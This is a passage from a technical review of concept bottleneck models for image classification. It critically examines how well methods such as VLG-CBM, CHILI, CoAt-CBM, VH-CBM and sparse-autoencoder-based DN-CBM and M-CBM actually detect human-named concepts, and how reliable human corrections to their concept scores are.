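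These results are weaker evidence about detecting concepts in images than the terms suggest. The reference scores for the news task are similarities computed by CLIP and a text model, not human labels. For the birds, they come from a version of CLIP that Moreau and colleagues fine-tuned on CUB's attributes. A low error therefore means agreement with another model. The bird task also included written descriptions generated from the attributes, so a model could get "red belly" from the text without using the photograph. The label-free CBM's very high errors are partly due to scale, because the cosine-cubed loss compares standardised scores and does not constrain the size of the model's outputs.

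### What corrections test

Interventions seem to avoid such measurement problems. If a model uses its concepts as people do, replacing wrong concept scores with right ones should improve its predictions. Koh and colleagues had already found that such corrections made a leaky knee model slightly worse. Almudévar and colleagues found that correcting several concepts sometimes increased the error of ordinary CBMs too. Hard concepts reduced the problem, and the MCBM with a small or medium γ gained most from corrections. On the news task of Moreau and colleagues, only f-CBM improved consistently. CT-CBM got worse, the label-free CBM hardly changed, and the independent CBM improved at first and then lost a little of that gain.

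A correction, however, tests only the final layer. It replaces the concept layer's score with a label, so a good result shows that the final layer responds sensibly to that number, but not that the concept layer can produce it from an image. A steep rise in accuracy can also be a sign of poor concept detectors. If the concept layer of an independently trained CBM were replaced with one that gave random scores, accuracy would start near chance and climb steeply as a user supplied the true concepts.

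In one experiment, Espinosa Zarlenga trained an ordinary network without a concept loss, but replaced some of its units with concept labels when computing the endpoint loss during training. The trained network responded well to corrections of these units. The units predicted their concepts with a mean AUC of 80.79%, so they had learned something about the concepts, or about the species that share them, but much less than units trained to predict concept labels. The network's response to corrections would not have revealed this difference.

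Users also have to know which number to enter. For a unit that contains log-odds, certainty would require an infinite value, so users usually enter the 95th percentile of the unit's values for "present" and the 5th for "absent". In the example of the two red-bellied species, the 95th percentile corresponds to the 0.9 score the model gives species A, so a user who enters "present" is in effect entering "species A". In a label-free CBM, the scores are standardised, so setting one to zero means "average" rather than "absent".

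### When correcting some concepts does harm

Most tests emphasise the effect of a simulated expert correcting more and more concepts, up to all of them. A real user of a model with hundreds of concepts will correct only a few. *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-Based Models* (Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues, 2026), co-authored by Espinosa Zarlenga, studies that situation. Its results qualify the earlier defence of leakage.

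Correcting only some of the concepts can make a right prediction wrong, because errors sometimes cancel. Suppose a model adds its scores for "red belly" and "red wing" and predicts species A if the total is below 1.2. A bird of species A has a red belly and no red on its wings, but the model scores the belly 0.6 and the wing 0.4. The total is 1.0, so the prediction is right. If a user corrects the belly to 1.0, the total rises to 1.4 and the prediction becomes wrong. If she then corrects the wing to 0, the total returns to 1.0 and the prediction is right again.

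Verghese and colleagues prove that the conditions for benign leakage don't rule out harm, even when a user corrects every concept on the list. Their proof uses one known concept C and one factor U missing from the list, each 0 or 1 with equal probability. The correct answer is C + b·U, where b > 1. The model's concept score Ĉ is sometimes wrong. A free unit Z is 0 if Ĉ and U are equal and 1 if they differ, so the final layer can recover U by comparing Z with Ĉ.

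Let b be 3, C be 1 and U be 0, so that the correct answer is 1. The concept score is wrongly 0, which equals U, so Z is 0. The final layer recovers U = 0 and outputs 0, an error of 1. A user then corrects the score to 1. Z is still 0 and no longer matches the score, so the final layer computes U as 1 and outputs 1 + 3 = 4, an error of 3. The correction therefore raises the squared error from 1 to 9, and a larger b would raise it further. Localisation holds exactly here, and sufficiency holds as closely as one likes if concept errors are rare enough. A linear final layer couldn't make this comparison between Z and Ĉ, so the proof shows that the two conditions permit this problem, not how common it is.

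Verghese and colleagues used CUB to test how common harmful corrections are. They drew 80 lists of 50 concepts from its 312 attributes and trained hybrid models on each list. They then corrected the concepts in 512 random orders and recorded the average label loss after each step. A correction counts as harmful if it leaves this loss higher than it was before any correction.

With the endpoint loss, correcting all 50 concepts slightly lowered the average loss, but 91.2% of the orders passed through a harmful state on the way. To prevent this, Verghese and colleagues added a monotonic loss, which penalises the model in training whenever one more true correction raises the label loss. The share of orders with a harmful state fell to 51.4%. Species accuracy stayed at about 78% in all versions, but both forms of intervention training made the concept scores somewhat less accurate.

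The harm was small on average. The worst partial state raised the loss by 0.0054 with the endpoint loss alone and by 0.0004 with both. If this is the usual log loss, an increase of 0.0054 would lower the probability of the right species from 50% to 49.7%. An order counts as harmful however small the increase, so the 91.2% figure makes the harm look greater than it was. But these are averages over many photographs, and large losses on some can be offset by large gains on others. CUB's labels also contain mistakes, so if the experiment used the workers' original labels, some "corrections" will have replaced a right score with a wrong one.

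Less complete lists led to more harm, both on CUB and in simulations where Verghese and colleagues controlled how much of the task the list left out. Most practical lists are incomplete, so a user can't assume that each true correction improves the prediction. If the model has a linear final layer and no side channel, she can calculate exactly how a new score will change each class total. To know whether that change is likely to be an improvement, she needs evidence from tests that corrected a few concepts at a time, as she would, on images that people had labelled individually.

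Models that take their concepts from CLIP usually lack such labels. The endpoint and monotonic losses need them too, because both train the model on true concept values. Espinosa Zarlenga applied the endpoint loss to CIFAR-10 with labels from a label-free pipeline, and the loss made leaky models respond well to corrections. But the corrections in that test came from the same kind of labels, so the test could show only that the models responded well to the pipeline's labels.

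## Methods that keep the chosen concepts and improve their detection

A dermatologist who judges moles by fixed criteria, such as irregular streaks or a blue-whitish veil, needs a model that reports those criteria. If CLIP can't detect the veil from its name, she can't replace the veil with a concept that CLIP detects better. Several groups have therefore kept the chosen concepts and changed how the model scores them. Some replace CLIP's scores with other training labels, others use different parts of CLIP's image encoder, and a few add a small number of human labels.

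### Labels from an object detector

Srivastava and colleagues train VLG-CBM with boxes that the object detector Grounding DINO draws on the training images. They start with a language model's list of visual features for each class, as the label-free CBM does. They give the detector each image with the phrases for its class. The detector returns boxes, each with a phrase and a confidence between 0 and 1, and they discard every box at 0.15 or below. Suppose the phrases for the cardinal are "red crest", "black mask" and "long tail", and their best boxes in one photograph have confidences of 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10. The photograph gets the label 1 for the crest and the mask, and 0 for the tail and every phrase on other species' lists.

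The method drops phrases that have no remaining box in the dataset, then trains the concept layer on frozen image features with the usual concept loss. Some training images are crops that contain a single box and are labelled only with that box's phrase. A sparse linear layer then predicts the class.

Dropping phrases without boxes is meant to leave only visible concepts, but the test is weak because one box anywhere in the dataset is enough to keep a phrase. Even "bird pizza" can pass. Training on labels helps when the features encode a concept that text can't be used to find. The concept layer can detect such a concept because it can learn any direction in the features.

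The confidence threshold doesn't seem to separate right boxes from wrong ones. When Srivastava and colleagues checked the detector's labels on CUB, raising the threshold from 0.10 to 0.20 lowered recall from 99% to 87%, but precision stayed between 71% and 72%. If confidence reflected whether the concept was in the photograph, discarding the least confident boxes should have raised precision. (This precision is also well below the 97% that Debole and colleagues measured for the same detector on the same dataset.)

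VLG-CBM's advantage in class accuracy is largest when each class may use only five concepts. On ImageNet with CLIP features, it beats the label-free CBM by 6.9 points at that limit, but by 0.5 points on average over six limits from 5 to 30. Its explanations are also easier to read because fewer of them rely on absences, such as "not white stripes above the eyes". On CUB, absences make up 0.56% of the main reasons in its explanations, compared with 23.1% for the label-free CBM.

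Srivastava and colleagues showed paid workers the five main reasons from each of two models side by side and asked which explanation was more reasonable. On a scale from 1 to 5, where 3 means equally reasonable and higher scores favour VLG-CBM, VLG-CBM averaged 3.33 against the label-free CBM. With 600 ratings, the preference is unlikely to be due to chance, but it is small. An explanation can also seem reasonable because it describes the species correctly, even if the model did not find those features in the photograph.

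The Waterbirds dataset, which pastes birds from CUB onto other scenes, gives some indirect evidence about concept detection. The original network's accuracy fell from 76.70% on CUB to 69.83% on Waterbirds, and VLG-CBM's fell from 75.79% to the same 69.83%. Koh and colleagues had found their CBMs much less sensitive to new backgrounds than an ordinary network. VLG-CBM shows almost none of that benefit, perhaps because its features come from a frozen network that had already learned to use the background.

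Srivastava and colleagues compared the detector's labels with human labels, but did not do the same for the trained concept layer's scores. Debole and colleagues tested those scores and found that they were better than the label-free CBM's only on CUB, where the species labels may have helped.

### Keeping the object's part of the CLIP score

Kazmierczak and colleagues built CHILI after finding that CLIP's score for "tail" hardly depends on whether a tail is visible. CHILI leaves CLIP and the concept's text vector unchanged. It tries to remove the part of the score that comes from the tail's surroundings, so that the text vector can be used to detect the tail itself.

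CHILI starts by splitting the CLIP score into contributions A(i, l, h), one for each image patch i, layer l and attention head h, plus a small remainder ε. For each head, the contributions of all patches form a map, A(l, h). A median filter replaces each value in the map with the median of its neighbourhood, giving a smoothed map, M(l, h). The difference between the two maps, R(l, h), contains the isolated high values that CHILI leaves out.

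Each head then gets a weight according to how well its map matches the outline of the named object:

w(l, h) = average of [1 − exp(−α · IoU)]

To compute IoU (intersection over union), one marks the patches where the smoothed map is above its own average, counts those that lie on the object, and divides by the number of patches that are marked, on the object or both. The constant α sets how quickly the weight rises with the overlap. The average runs over the training images, with one randomly chosen concept and its outline for each image. The score then splits into

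CLIP score = Σ w·M + Σ (1 − w)·M + Σ R + ε

and CHILI keeps only the first sum, the object part.

Suppose a fox's tail covers 10 patches. One head marks 12 patches, 8 of them on the tail, so its IoU is 8/14, or 0.57. Another marks 20 patches, 2 of them on the tail, so its IoU is 2/28, or 0.07. If these overlaps are typical and α is 2, the weights are 0.68 and 0.13. If each head contributes 0.010 to the CLIP score, CHILI keeps 0.0068 from the first and 0.0013 from the second. But each weight applies to the head's entire map, so the contributions kept from the first head include some from patches outside the tail.

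Kazmierczak and colleagues tested the object part on their photographs, which show the same class with and without the concept. The table shows the AUC, where 0.5 is chance level. Locate-then-correct is an earlier method that searches for the attention heads responsible for false detections.

| Score | MonumAI | ImageNet | CUB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contributions of all heads, unweighted | 0.550 | 0.495 | 0.485 |
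| Locate-then-correct | 0.555 | 0.566 | 0.532 |
| CHILI | 0.587 | 0.596 | 0.533 |

CHILI improves detection on all three datasets, but not enough to make the scores useful. A photograph that shows the part scores higher than one that doesn't only about 60% of the time on ImageNet and 53% on CUB. The team attributes some of the remaining failures to the many close-ups among the photographs without the part. The method also ignores how earlier layers influence later ones and assumes that each head deals mainly with objects or mainly with context.

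The maps improved a little too. In a test of outlining concepts in ImageNet photographs, the average IoU with the true outline rose from 46.2% to 47.7%, and from 57.1% to 60.2% for whole objects. A better outline helps a user see where a score comes from, but it doesn't show that the score falls when the object is missing.

Using the object part in a CBM lowered class accuracy from 74.67% to 74.34% on MonumAI, from 73.55% to 72.80% on ImageNet and from 65.05% to 64.90% on CUB. Kazmierczak and colleagues consider these losses small and worth accepting for more faithful explanations. They take the result on CUB as a sign that the model relied mostly on the objects, but it fits better with an object part that still contains most of the context. The CLIP scores for CUB's bird parts had barely responded to the parts, so if CHILI had removed most of the context from those scores, accuracy should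 probably have changed more.

CHILI also needs outlines of the concepts, which take longer to draw than yes-or-no labels. Anyone who has the outlines also knows which concepts each image shows, and can train an ordinary probe. Kazmierczak and colleagues don't compare CHILI with such a probe. The head weights are the same for every concept, so they might work for concepts without outlines, which would be an advantage over a probe.

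### A learned query for each concept

A CLIP score uses one summary vector per image, which may lack details that the patch vectors contain. Zhong, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Concept-wise Attention for Fine-grained Concept Bottleneck Models*, give each concept its own way of reading the patches. Their model, CoAt-CBM, learns a query vector qⱼ for each concept j and compares it with a key vector kᵢ computed from each patch i (the summary vector counts as an extra patch):

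αᵢⱼ = softmax over i of (kᵢ · qⱼ / √d)

eⱼ = Σᵢ αᵢⱼ · vᵢ

ĉⱼ = cosine similarity of eⱼ and tⱼ

Here d is the length of the query, vᵢ is a second vector computed from patch i, and tⱼ is CLIP's text vector for the concept. The query for "short bill" can therefore put most of its weight on patches around the bill, and the query for "white wingbars" can put most of its weight on the wings. This could help detect concepts that are encoded in the patch vectors but not in the summary vector. Because training adjusts eⱼ to match tⱼ, the original CLIP doesn't have to match the concept's name to the right images.

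The usual concept loss treats each concept separately. Zhong and colleagues wanted scores that reflect the fact that some concepts exclude others, so they added a loss that compares concepts within one image:

loss = −log [ Σ₊ exp(ĉⱼ/τ) / (Σ₊ exp(ĉⱼ/τ) + Σ₋ exp(ĉⱼ/τ)) ]

Σ₊ sums over the concepts listed for the image's class, Σ₋ sums over all other concepts, and τ is a constant. The loss falls when the scores of the class's concepts rise above the others.

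This formula separates the concepts of one class from those of all other classes, rather than separating mutually exclusive concepts such as a red and a blue belly. The class alone determines the labels, so a picture of a flycatcher with its wings hidden still counts as a positive example for "white wingbars", and a concept layer that recognised species perfectly could reach a very low loss. VLG-CBM at least used a detector to look for each concept in the image.

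The loss also does little to train each concept individually. Suppose there are three concepts, two from the image's class and one from another class. If ĉⱼ/τ is 5 for one of the class's concepts and 0 for the other two concepts, the loss is 0.007. Raising the class's second concept to 5 as well would lower the loss by only 0.003.

With the larger version of CLIP, CoAt-CBM reaches a class accuracy of 89.13% on CUB, compared with 85.48% for a linear classifier on the same encoder's features. On SKIN-40, a set of skin images, it reaches 82.50%, compared with 79.25% for the linear classifier and 49.99% for LaBo.

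To assess the concepts, Zhong and colleagues had GPT-4o judge whether each of the highest-scoring concepts for a test image was relevant to that image. If the list had k concepts for the image's class, they took the top k.

| Model | CIFAR-10: class accuracy, relevant concepts | CUB: class accuracy, relevant concepts | SKIN-40: class accuracy, relevant concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw CLIP scores | 95.15%, 37.98% | 62.21%, 36.10% | 22.25%, 40.76% |
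| CoAt-CBM without the added loss | 98.43%, 9.88% | 88.47%, 37.61% | 81.75%, 52.57% |
| CoAt-CBM | 98.51%, 89.64% | 89.13%, 72.49% | 82.50%, 77.16% |

In the second row, a CIFAR-10 model with 98% class accuracy had relevant top concepts only one time in ten. Adding the loss raised relevance by 80 points and class accuracy by less than 0.1 points.

The third row is weaker evidence of detection than it looks, because a model could recognise the class and then give high scores to everything on that class's list. Most of those phrases would be true of a typical photograph of the class, so GPT-4o would probably call them relevant. A control that does this would show how much of the 72.49% on CUB comes from recognising the species, but Zhong and colleagues don't report one. GPT-4o may also be unreliable on fine details, since even the newer GPT-4.1 often disagreed with the human labels on CUB.

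### Concepts for an ordinary classifier, without CLIP

A hospital that already has an accurate classifier may want explanations of that network, not of CLIP. Sammani and colleagues attach text concepts to such a classifier without using CLIP, concept labels or class labels. They put each class name in a prompt such as "an image of a goldfish" and encode it as a vector u(y), using a small text encoder trained only on text. They then train a small network to map the classifier's image features to a vector f̃ in the same space.

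Let o(y) be the probability that the original classifier gives to class y, and let s(y) = f̃ · u(y). Training minimises

loss = −Σ_y o(y) · log [ exp(s(y)) / Σ_y′ exp(s(y′)) ]

which makes the class probabilities in text space match those of the original classifier. The original network and the text encoder remain frozen. Afterwards, any word can serve as a concept. If cⱼ is its text vector, the concept score is f̃ · cⱼ, and the weight of the concept for class y is the text similarity cⱼ · u(y). The class total is

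total(y) = Σⱼ (f̃ · cⱼ) · (cⱼ · u(y))

so the final layer needs no training either. A user can change the list at any time by encoding new words.

With 20,000 common English words as concepts, a standard ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet fell from 76.1% to 73.9%, and the accuracy of the best of the 40 networks fell from 87.5% to 86.4%. Sammani and colleagues report that their approach beats CBMs built on CLIP, but much of that lead comes from starting with stronger classifiers. With a basic ViT-B/16 network, their approach reached 79.3%, about the same as the 79.5% of the best CBM built on a version of CLIP with the same architecture.

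The method aims to make concepts reachable from text, but its training contains nothing about concepts in images. The score for "fins" is high for a goldfish mainly because the text encoder places "fins" near "goldfish". For ImageNet, the mathematics makes this limit quite strict. The text vectors have 384 numbers and there are 1,000 class vectors, which almost certainly cover all 384 directions. In that case f̃ can be worked out from the 1,000 values s(y), and each concept score is a fixed weighted sum of them:

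ĉⱼ = Σ_y a(j, y) · s(y)

where the coefficients a(j, y) depend only on the texts. Two photographs with the same class scores get the same score for every concept, even if only one shows the fins. A visible fin might still shift the class scores slightly, for instance towards other fish, but nothing in the training links that shift to the word "fins".

The failures that Sammani and colleagues list fit this account. For the drake, a male duck, the top concepts include "Rihanna" and "lyric", because the text encoder associates the name with the musician. For the African grey, a parrot, they include "Tanzania" and "purple". These words can't have come from the photographs. Sammani and colleagues point out that such words make up only about 0.01% of the class total and that the problem is milder with concept lists written for ImageNet. But a more suitable list removes the odd words without changing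 how the model computes the scores.

The same doubt applies to the dumbbell example, which Sammani and colleagues present as a success. The top concept for a dumbbell is about lifting an arm, and they take this as evidence that the classifier learned to associate dumbbells with the arms in its training photographs. But the text encoder would probably connect dumbbells with lifting even if those photographs had contained no arms.

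They measured the accuracy of the concepts by comparing the top concepts with CLIP's, and found normalised mutual information of 0.68 to 0.71, where 1 is perfect agreement. But CLIP's own scores are poor on the tests with human labels. They also changed concept scores by hand on 140 photographs of waterbirds and landbirds, where the models started at 53% to 54% accuracy, close to guessing. Reducing all scores except those of bird concepts to a tenth of their value raised accuracy by 4 to 6 percentage points, or 6 to 9 photographs. This tests how the scores affect the class total, not whether the scores are right.

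### A small number of human labels

If the features encode a concept but its name doesn't detect it, the most direct remedy is to label some images. Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2026), in *Concepts Worth Having*, designed a model for users who can afford to label only a few. In their VH-CBM, an expert labels all the concepts in a small share of the training images, and a Gaussian process spreads those labels to the rest. A Gaussian process is a statistical method that predicts a value for a new point from labelled points nearby and also estimates how uncertain the prediction is. Here "nearby" refers to distance between feature vectors:

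K(z, z′) = a² · exp( −‖z − z′‖² / (2ρ²) )

When a and ρ are both 1, a labelled image at distance 0.5 has a similarity of 0.88 to the new one, and an image at distance 2 has a similarity of 0.14, so the closer image has far more influence on the prediction. The boundary between "present" and "absent" can be curved, so the method can also detect concepts that a linear probe would miss. Options that exclude one another, such as the colours of one object, share a softmax, so a higher probability for red lowers the probability for blue.

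Debole and colleagues tested VH-CBM on four datasets with features from CLIP and from DINOv3, an image encoder trained without text. With labels for as little as 1% of the data, it predicted concepts more accurately than CBMs that rely on labels from pretrained models. Its probabilities were also better calibrated, meaning they were closer to the actual frequencies. More labels improved concept accuracy further. The uncertainty estimates also helped choose which concepts the expert should label next.

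This tests detection directly, but VH-CBM has an advantage because its training labels come from the same source as the test labels. It can therefore learn the labellers' conventions as well as the concept. A dermatologist who labels images by her own criteria wants the model to learn those conventions.

Labeling one percent of a dataset can give very few positive examples of a rare concept. With 6,000 images and 112 concepts, one percent is 60 images, which require 6,720 judgments instead of 672,000. A concept that occurs in one image in ten would have about six positive examples, and one that occurs in one in fifty would probably have one or two. An expert whose concepts are rare would have to choose the images deliberately.

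A few labels can also train a model to attend to the right part of an image. *Spatially Grounded Concept Bottleneck Models via Part-Factorized Attention* (2026) describes a CBM with an extra loss that pulls the centre of its attention for each part towards a point people marked in the image. With marks on well under 1% of the training images, a few dozen in all, the model reached about three-quarters of its pointing accuracy with marks on every image. Class accuracy stayed the same throughout, even when the model attended to the wrong place, so only the comparison with the marked points revealed the improvement. Attending to the belly rules out a "red belly" score that comes mostly from the head, though the model may still misread the belly's colour.

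### Cost and evidence

The methods differ more in the evidence that they improve detection than in the computing they need. The table leaves out any labels that the final layer needs to learn the classes.

| Method | Sense of "detectable" it addresses | Labels needed | Main computing cost | Evidence of better detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VLG-CBM | visible (filter), encoded (trained layer) | none by hand | running a detector on every training image | human labels, with a clear gain only on CUB |
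| CHILI | reachable from text | outlines of concepts | computing the head weights, without retraining CLIP | human part labels within a class, with a small gain |
| CoAt-CBM | encoded, in the patch vectors | a list of concepts for each class | training on one graphics card | GPT-4o's judgments |
| CLIP-free CBM | reachable from text | none | training a small network on one graphics card | agreement with CLIP |
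| VH-CBM | encoded | expert labels for about 1% of images | fitting one Gaussian process per concept | human labels, with gains over models that use pretrained labellers |
| Part-factorised attention | encoded | marked points in a few dozen images | training the attention layers | human-marked points, for location only |

VLG-CBM asks its detector only about the phrases for an image's own class, which gives away the class. Asking about every phrase would avoid this but take much more computation. If a list for ImageNet has 4,500 phrases and the detector can look for ten at a time, asking about the ten phrases for an image's own class takes one run per image, while asking about all of them takes 450, or nearly 600 million runs for 1.3 million images. Labeling only a sample would take less computation. De Santis and colleagues label at most about 1,000 images per concept and leave all other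 image-concept pairs out of the loss. They use this for concepts found in a network's features, but it would work equally well for a fixed list.

For the dermatologist, VH-CBM is the most promising of these methods, because it learns from her own judgments and has been compared with human labels. A linear probe trained on the same labels is simpler and worth trying first. She can check either one by labelling 100 new images for one criterion, half with it and half without. The standard error of an AUC near 0.6 would then be about 0.06, small enough to tell a detector like CHILI's from one with an AUC of 0.9. Both halves should contain the same mix of diagnoses, so that a model can't score well by recognising the disease.

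## Models built from concepts found in the features

A dermatologist with fixed criteria can't replace them, but many users have no particular concepts in mind. A developer who wants to know why a classifier mistook a bus station for an airport will accept any concepts that describe what the model responds to. She can therefore look for patterns in the features first and then name them, rather than write a list of concepts and hope that the features encode them.

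*Discover-then-Name* (Rao, Mahajan and colleagues, 2024) builds a CBM for CLIP, called DN-CBM, by finding concepts in CLIP's features and then naming them. Each concept score measures a pattern in those features, so the features can't lack the information the score needs, but the concept can still have the wrong name.

### Finding the patterns

A single number in a feature vector seldom has a clear meaning, and it often responds to several unrelated things. A common explanation is that the network represents more concepts than there are numbers in the vector. It can do this by giving each concept its own direction and letting the directions overlap, because only a few concepts occur in any one image.

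A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that tries to recover these directions. It turns the feature vector z into a longer list of activations h, and then rebuilds z from them:

h = ReLU(Ez)

ẑ = h₁d₁ + h₂d₂ + … + hₘdₘ

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each entry of h belongs to one unit, and the dictionary vector dᵢ is the direction that unit i adds to the rebuilt vector when it is active. Training learns the matrix E and all the dictionary vectors by minimising

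loss = ‖ẑ − z‖² + λ · Σᵢ hᵢ

The first term is small when the rebuilt vector is close to the original. The second is small when few units are active, and λ sets its weight.

In an invented example, each feature vector has two numbers and the SAE's dictionary has three vectors, (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The SAE can rebuild an image's feature vector of (1.2, 1.6) exactly from the first two dictionary vectors, with activations of 1.2 and 1.6, or from the third alone, with an activation of 2. The activations add up to 2.8 in the first case and 2 in the second, so the loss is lower with the single unit. If many images have feature vectors along (0.6, 0.8), perhaps because they all show fog, training can lower the loss by giving fog its own unit.

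The loss doesn't measure whether people can recognise what a unit represents, so a unit doesn't have to correspond to a recognisable concept. Rao and colleagues acknowledge this, and rely on earlier work with language models in which many units had a clear meaning.

For their main tests, Rao and colleagues used a version of CLIP whose feature vectors have 1,024 numbers and trained an SAE with 8,192 units. The training images came from CC3M, a collection of about three million captioned pictures from the web, though training did not require the captions. They trained the SAE once and used the same units for four classification tasks.

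### Naming the units

DN-CBM takes its names from a list of the 20,000 most common English words. CLIP's text encoder T turns each word v into a vector, and unit i gets the word whose vector has the highest cosine similarity to the unit's dictionary vector:

name of unit i = the v that maximises cos(dᵢ, T(v))

(The formula in Rao and colleagues contains "arg min", which would choose the least similar word, but their description of the method makes clear that they take the most similar one.)

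The offset that all text vectors share has little effect on naming, because naming compares different words against one dictionary vector and the offset adds the same amount to every word's score. A word's vector can still point in the wrong direction for other reasons, as happened with CLIP in the tests with coloured cubes and animals.

A unit's name also depends on the vocabulary. The SAE had two units named "bridges", but judging by the images that activated them most, one responded to arch bridges and the other to suspension bridges. When Rao and colleagues added "arch bridge" and "suspension bridge" to the vocabulary, the units received those names. When they instead removed the word "bridge", the units were named "prague" and "lisbon", after cities with a well-known arch bridge and suspension bridge, respectively. A user who saw "lisbon" given as the reason for a classification would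 probably not think of a suspension bridge.

The method gives every unit a name, even if no word fits it well. A low similarity is a sign that the name may be wrong.

### What the accuracy measures

A sparse linear layer then predicts the class from the activations. The table gives class accuracy in percent, using the ViT-B/16 version of CLIP. The linear probe in the first row predicts the class directly from CLIP's features. CDM is the model that switches concepts on and off for each image.

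| Model | ImageNet | Places365 | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 80.2 | 55.1 | 96.2 | 83.1 |
| Label-free CBM | 75.4 | 50.6 | 94.6 | 77.4 |
| LaBo | 78.9 | not tested | 95.7 | 81.2 |
| CDM | 79.3 | 52.6 | 95.3 | 80.5 |
| DN-CBM | 79.5 | 55.1 | 96.0 | 82.1 |

DN-CBM comes within about one point of the linear probe on every dataset, and does so without a concept list written for the task. But this says little about whether its units are meaningful, because the final layer can reproduce an ordinary linear classifier, as it can with a long list of random words. If W holds that classifier's weights and D has the dictionary vectors as its columns, then

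Wẑ = W(Dh) = (WD)h

If the SAE rebuilds the features well, a final layer with the weights WD must therefore be nearly as accurate as the linear probe, whatever names the units are given. Rao and colleagues penalised large weights, but they chose the strength of this penalty based on accuracy, and the options included zero.

Limiting the number of concepts per decision removes much of this spare capacity. When De Santis and colleagues limited DN-CBM to an average of five contributing concepts (NCC = 5), its accuracy on ImageNet with the same version of CLIP was 60.2%. The other 19 percentage points of accuracy depended on combining many units, most of which a user would never see in an explanation.

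### How well the names fit

Rao and colleagues tested the names in a survey of 22 respondents from their own institution. They sorted the 8,192 units by the similarity between each unit's dictionary vector and its name, then drew five at random from the top 2,000, five from the middle and five from the bottom 2,000. For each unit, respondents saw 12 images that activated it strongly, four from each of three datasets. They rated on a five-point scale whether the images shared a recognisable concept and, if so, whether the name described it. For comparison, the survey also included nine numbers from CLIP's own feature vector, named by another method.

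The SAE units did clearly better than CLIP's own numbers on both questions. But ratings were lower for units with lower similarity, and units in the bottom group often had no consistent meaning. One example shown to respondents before they started was a unit named "specified", whose images had nothing obvious in common. The bottom group represents about a quarter of all units. With only five units per group, the survey is too small to estimate how many of them are meaningless, but it shows that a developer should check the similarity before trusting a name.

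Twelve strongly activating images also can't show what a unit does on an ordinary photograph. A test with labels for each image comes closer to showing this. The SUN Attributes dataset contains scene photographs that people labelled with 102 attributes. Rao and colleagues used these attributes as the vocabulary and named each unit after the nearest one. They dropped units that matched their attribute poorly and merged units with the same name, taking the highest activation as the score. They then converted the scores to yes or no using a cut-off for each attribute, fitted on held-out images.

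The Jaccard index compares an image's predicted attributes with its labelled ones by dividing the number of attributes in both lists by the number in at least one. If people gave a photograph six attributes and the model predicts seven, of which two are right, the index is 2/11, or 18%. DN-CBM's units averaged 18.3%. Using CLIP directly to compare each image with each attribute's name gave 22.0%.

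Using discovered units therefore worked slightly worse than using the attribute's name, at least for attributes that someone else had chosen. This is unsurprising, because the SAE learned its units from other images, with no information about which attributes would matter, so each attribute has to be represented by whichever units are nearest. Discovery can help a developer choose a list of concepts that suits the features, but this test removes that advantage by fixing the list in advance. The result gives no reason to expect an SAE to improve detection of a concept that CLIP detects poorly from its name. Both figures are also low in absolute terms.

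### Birds, beaches and "clic"

An intervention test gives some support to the names assigned to the discovered concepts. Rao and colleagues trained DN-CBM on a version of Waterbirds in which every landbird in the training set appears on land and every waterbird on water. The test set mixes birds and backgrounds freely. They kept only the five concepts with the largest weights for each class, then used the names to sort these ten into birds ("sparrow", "parrot", "crow", "gull" and "ducks") and non-birds ("forest", "clic", "landing", "beach" and "canoeing"). Then they deleted one group or the other. The figures are accuracies in percent.

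| Concepts kept | All photographs | Landbird on land | Landbird on water | Waterbird on water | Waterbird on land |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All ten | 82.8 | 98.6 | 71.3 | 93.3 | 57.5 |
| Birds only | 89.4 | 96.8 | 86.6 | 91.4 | 71.3 |
| Other concepts only | 60.8 | 95.0 | 28.5 | 85.8 | 28.8 |

Deleting the non-bird concepts raised accuracy by 6.6 points overall and by about 14 or 15 points on the combinations missing from training. Without the bird concepts, the model mostly followed the background and got more than 70% of those combinations wrong. So the names were good enough for a person to separate units that respond mainly to birds from those that respond mainly to scenery.

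After the intervention left only bird concepts, the model recognised 91.4% of waterbirds on water but 71.3% of those on land, a gap of 20 points, down from 36. The same kinds of birds appear on both backgrounds, so some of the units with bird names must also respond to the background.

Another weakness is that a unit's name may not show what the unit responds to. The unit named "Clic" had one of the five largest weights for landbirds, but Rao and colleagues had to guess which group it belonged to. The bird concepts are kinds of bird, not bills or wing bars. They found no units for fine details such as the body parts in CUB, which they attribute to the size and nature of CC3M.

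Rao and colleagues also print explanations that include concepts absent from the photograph. Their model took an indoor bus station for an airport terminal partly because of "plane", and a lagoon for a lake mainly because of "canoeing". They suspect that CLIP or the SAE learned these associations from images in which the things usually occur together. Alternatively, the unit named "plane" might be responding correctly to large waiting halls and have the wrong name. The name of a specified concept defines what its score should measure, so a person can call the score mistaken. A discovered unit is defined only by its behaviour, so a developer who sees it active in a bus station can't tell from that photograph alone whether the detector or the label is wrong.

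Some explanations are nearly circular because the vocabulary contains the names of many classes. The concept "cliffs" explains the class "cliff", and "harbor" explains "harbor". Rao and colleagues left the class names in because they assume that the developer doesn't know the classes when naming the units.

### Treating the name as a hypothesis

De Santis and colleagues treat an SAE unit's name as "only a hypothesis" about what the unit responds to, so they don't use the SAE's activations as concept scores. To build their model, the mechanistic CBM (M-CBM), they use the SAE to suggest concepts and then train a new concept layer to detect what the names describe.

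M-CBM works with any image classifier because it needs neither CLIP's text encoder nor its image encoder. An SAE first learns units from the features the classifier computes on its training images. De Santis and colleagues then remove units that are rarely or never active, as long as this barely affects the classifier's performance on the rebuilt features. On their three datasets, the classifier kept at least 96% of its original accuracy when it used the rebuilt features.

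GPT-4.1 names each remaining unit from ten images that activate it and ten that don't. Heat maps mark the parts of the activating images that contribute most to the activation. Half of the inactive images are random, and the other half are those most similar to the activating ones, which should help GPT-4.1 identify the detail that activates the unit. The prompt forbids class names. A further step merges units whose names mean almost the same thing.

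For each name, GPT-4.1 then labels whether each of up to about 1,000 images shows the concept. The unit is strongly active on half of these images and inactive on the other half. The new concept layer learns from these labels, and a sparse linear layer learns to predict the class from the concept layer's scores.

GPT-4.1 can misinterpret the heat maps. For ordinary moles, it gave several units names about skin tone, probably because the map highlighted the skin around the mole. Relabelling the images limits the damage, because the concept layer is then trained to match the name. But it also weakens the guarantee that the features encode each concept, which was the reason to look for concepts in the features. Suppose a unit responds to a bird's head and GPT-4.1 calls it "long tail". The concept layer must then learn to detect long tails, which the features may encode no better than if a person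 had chosen the concept.

### Comparing the models at five concepts

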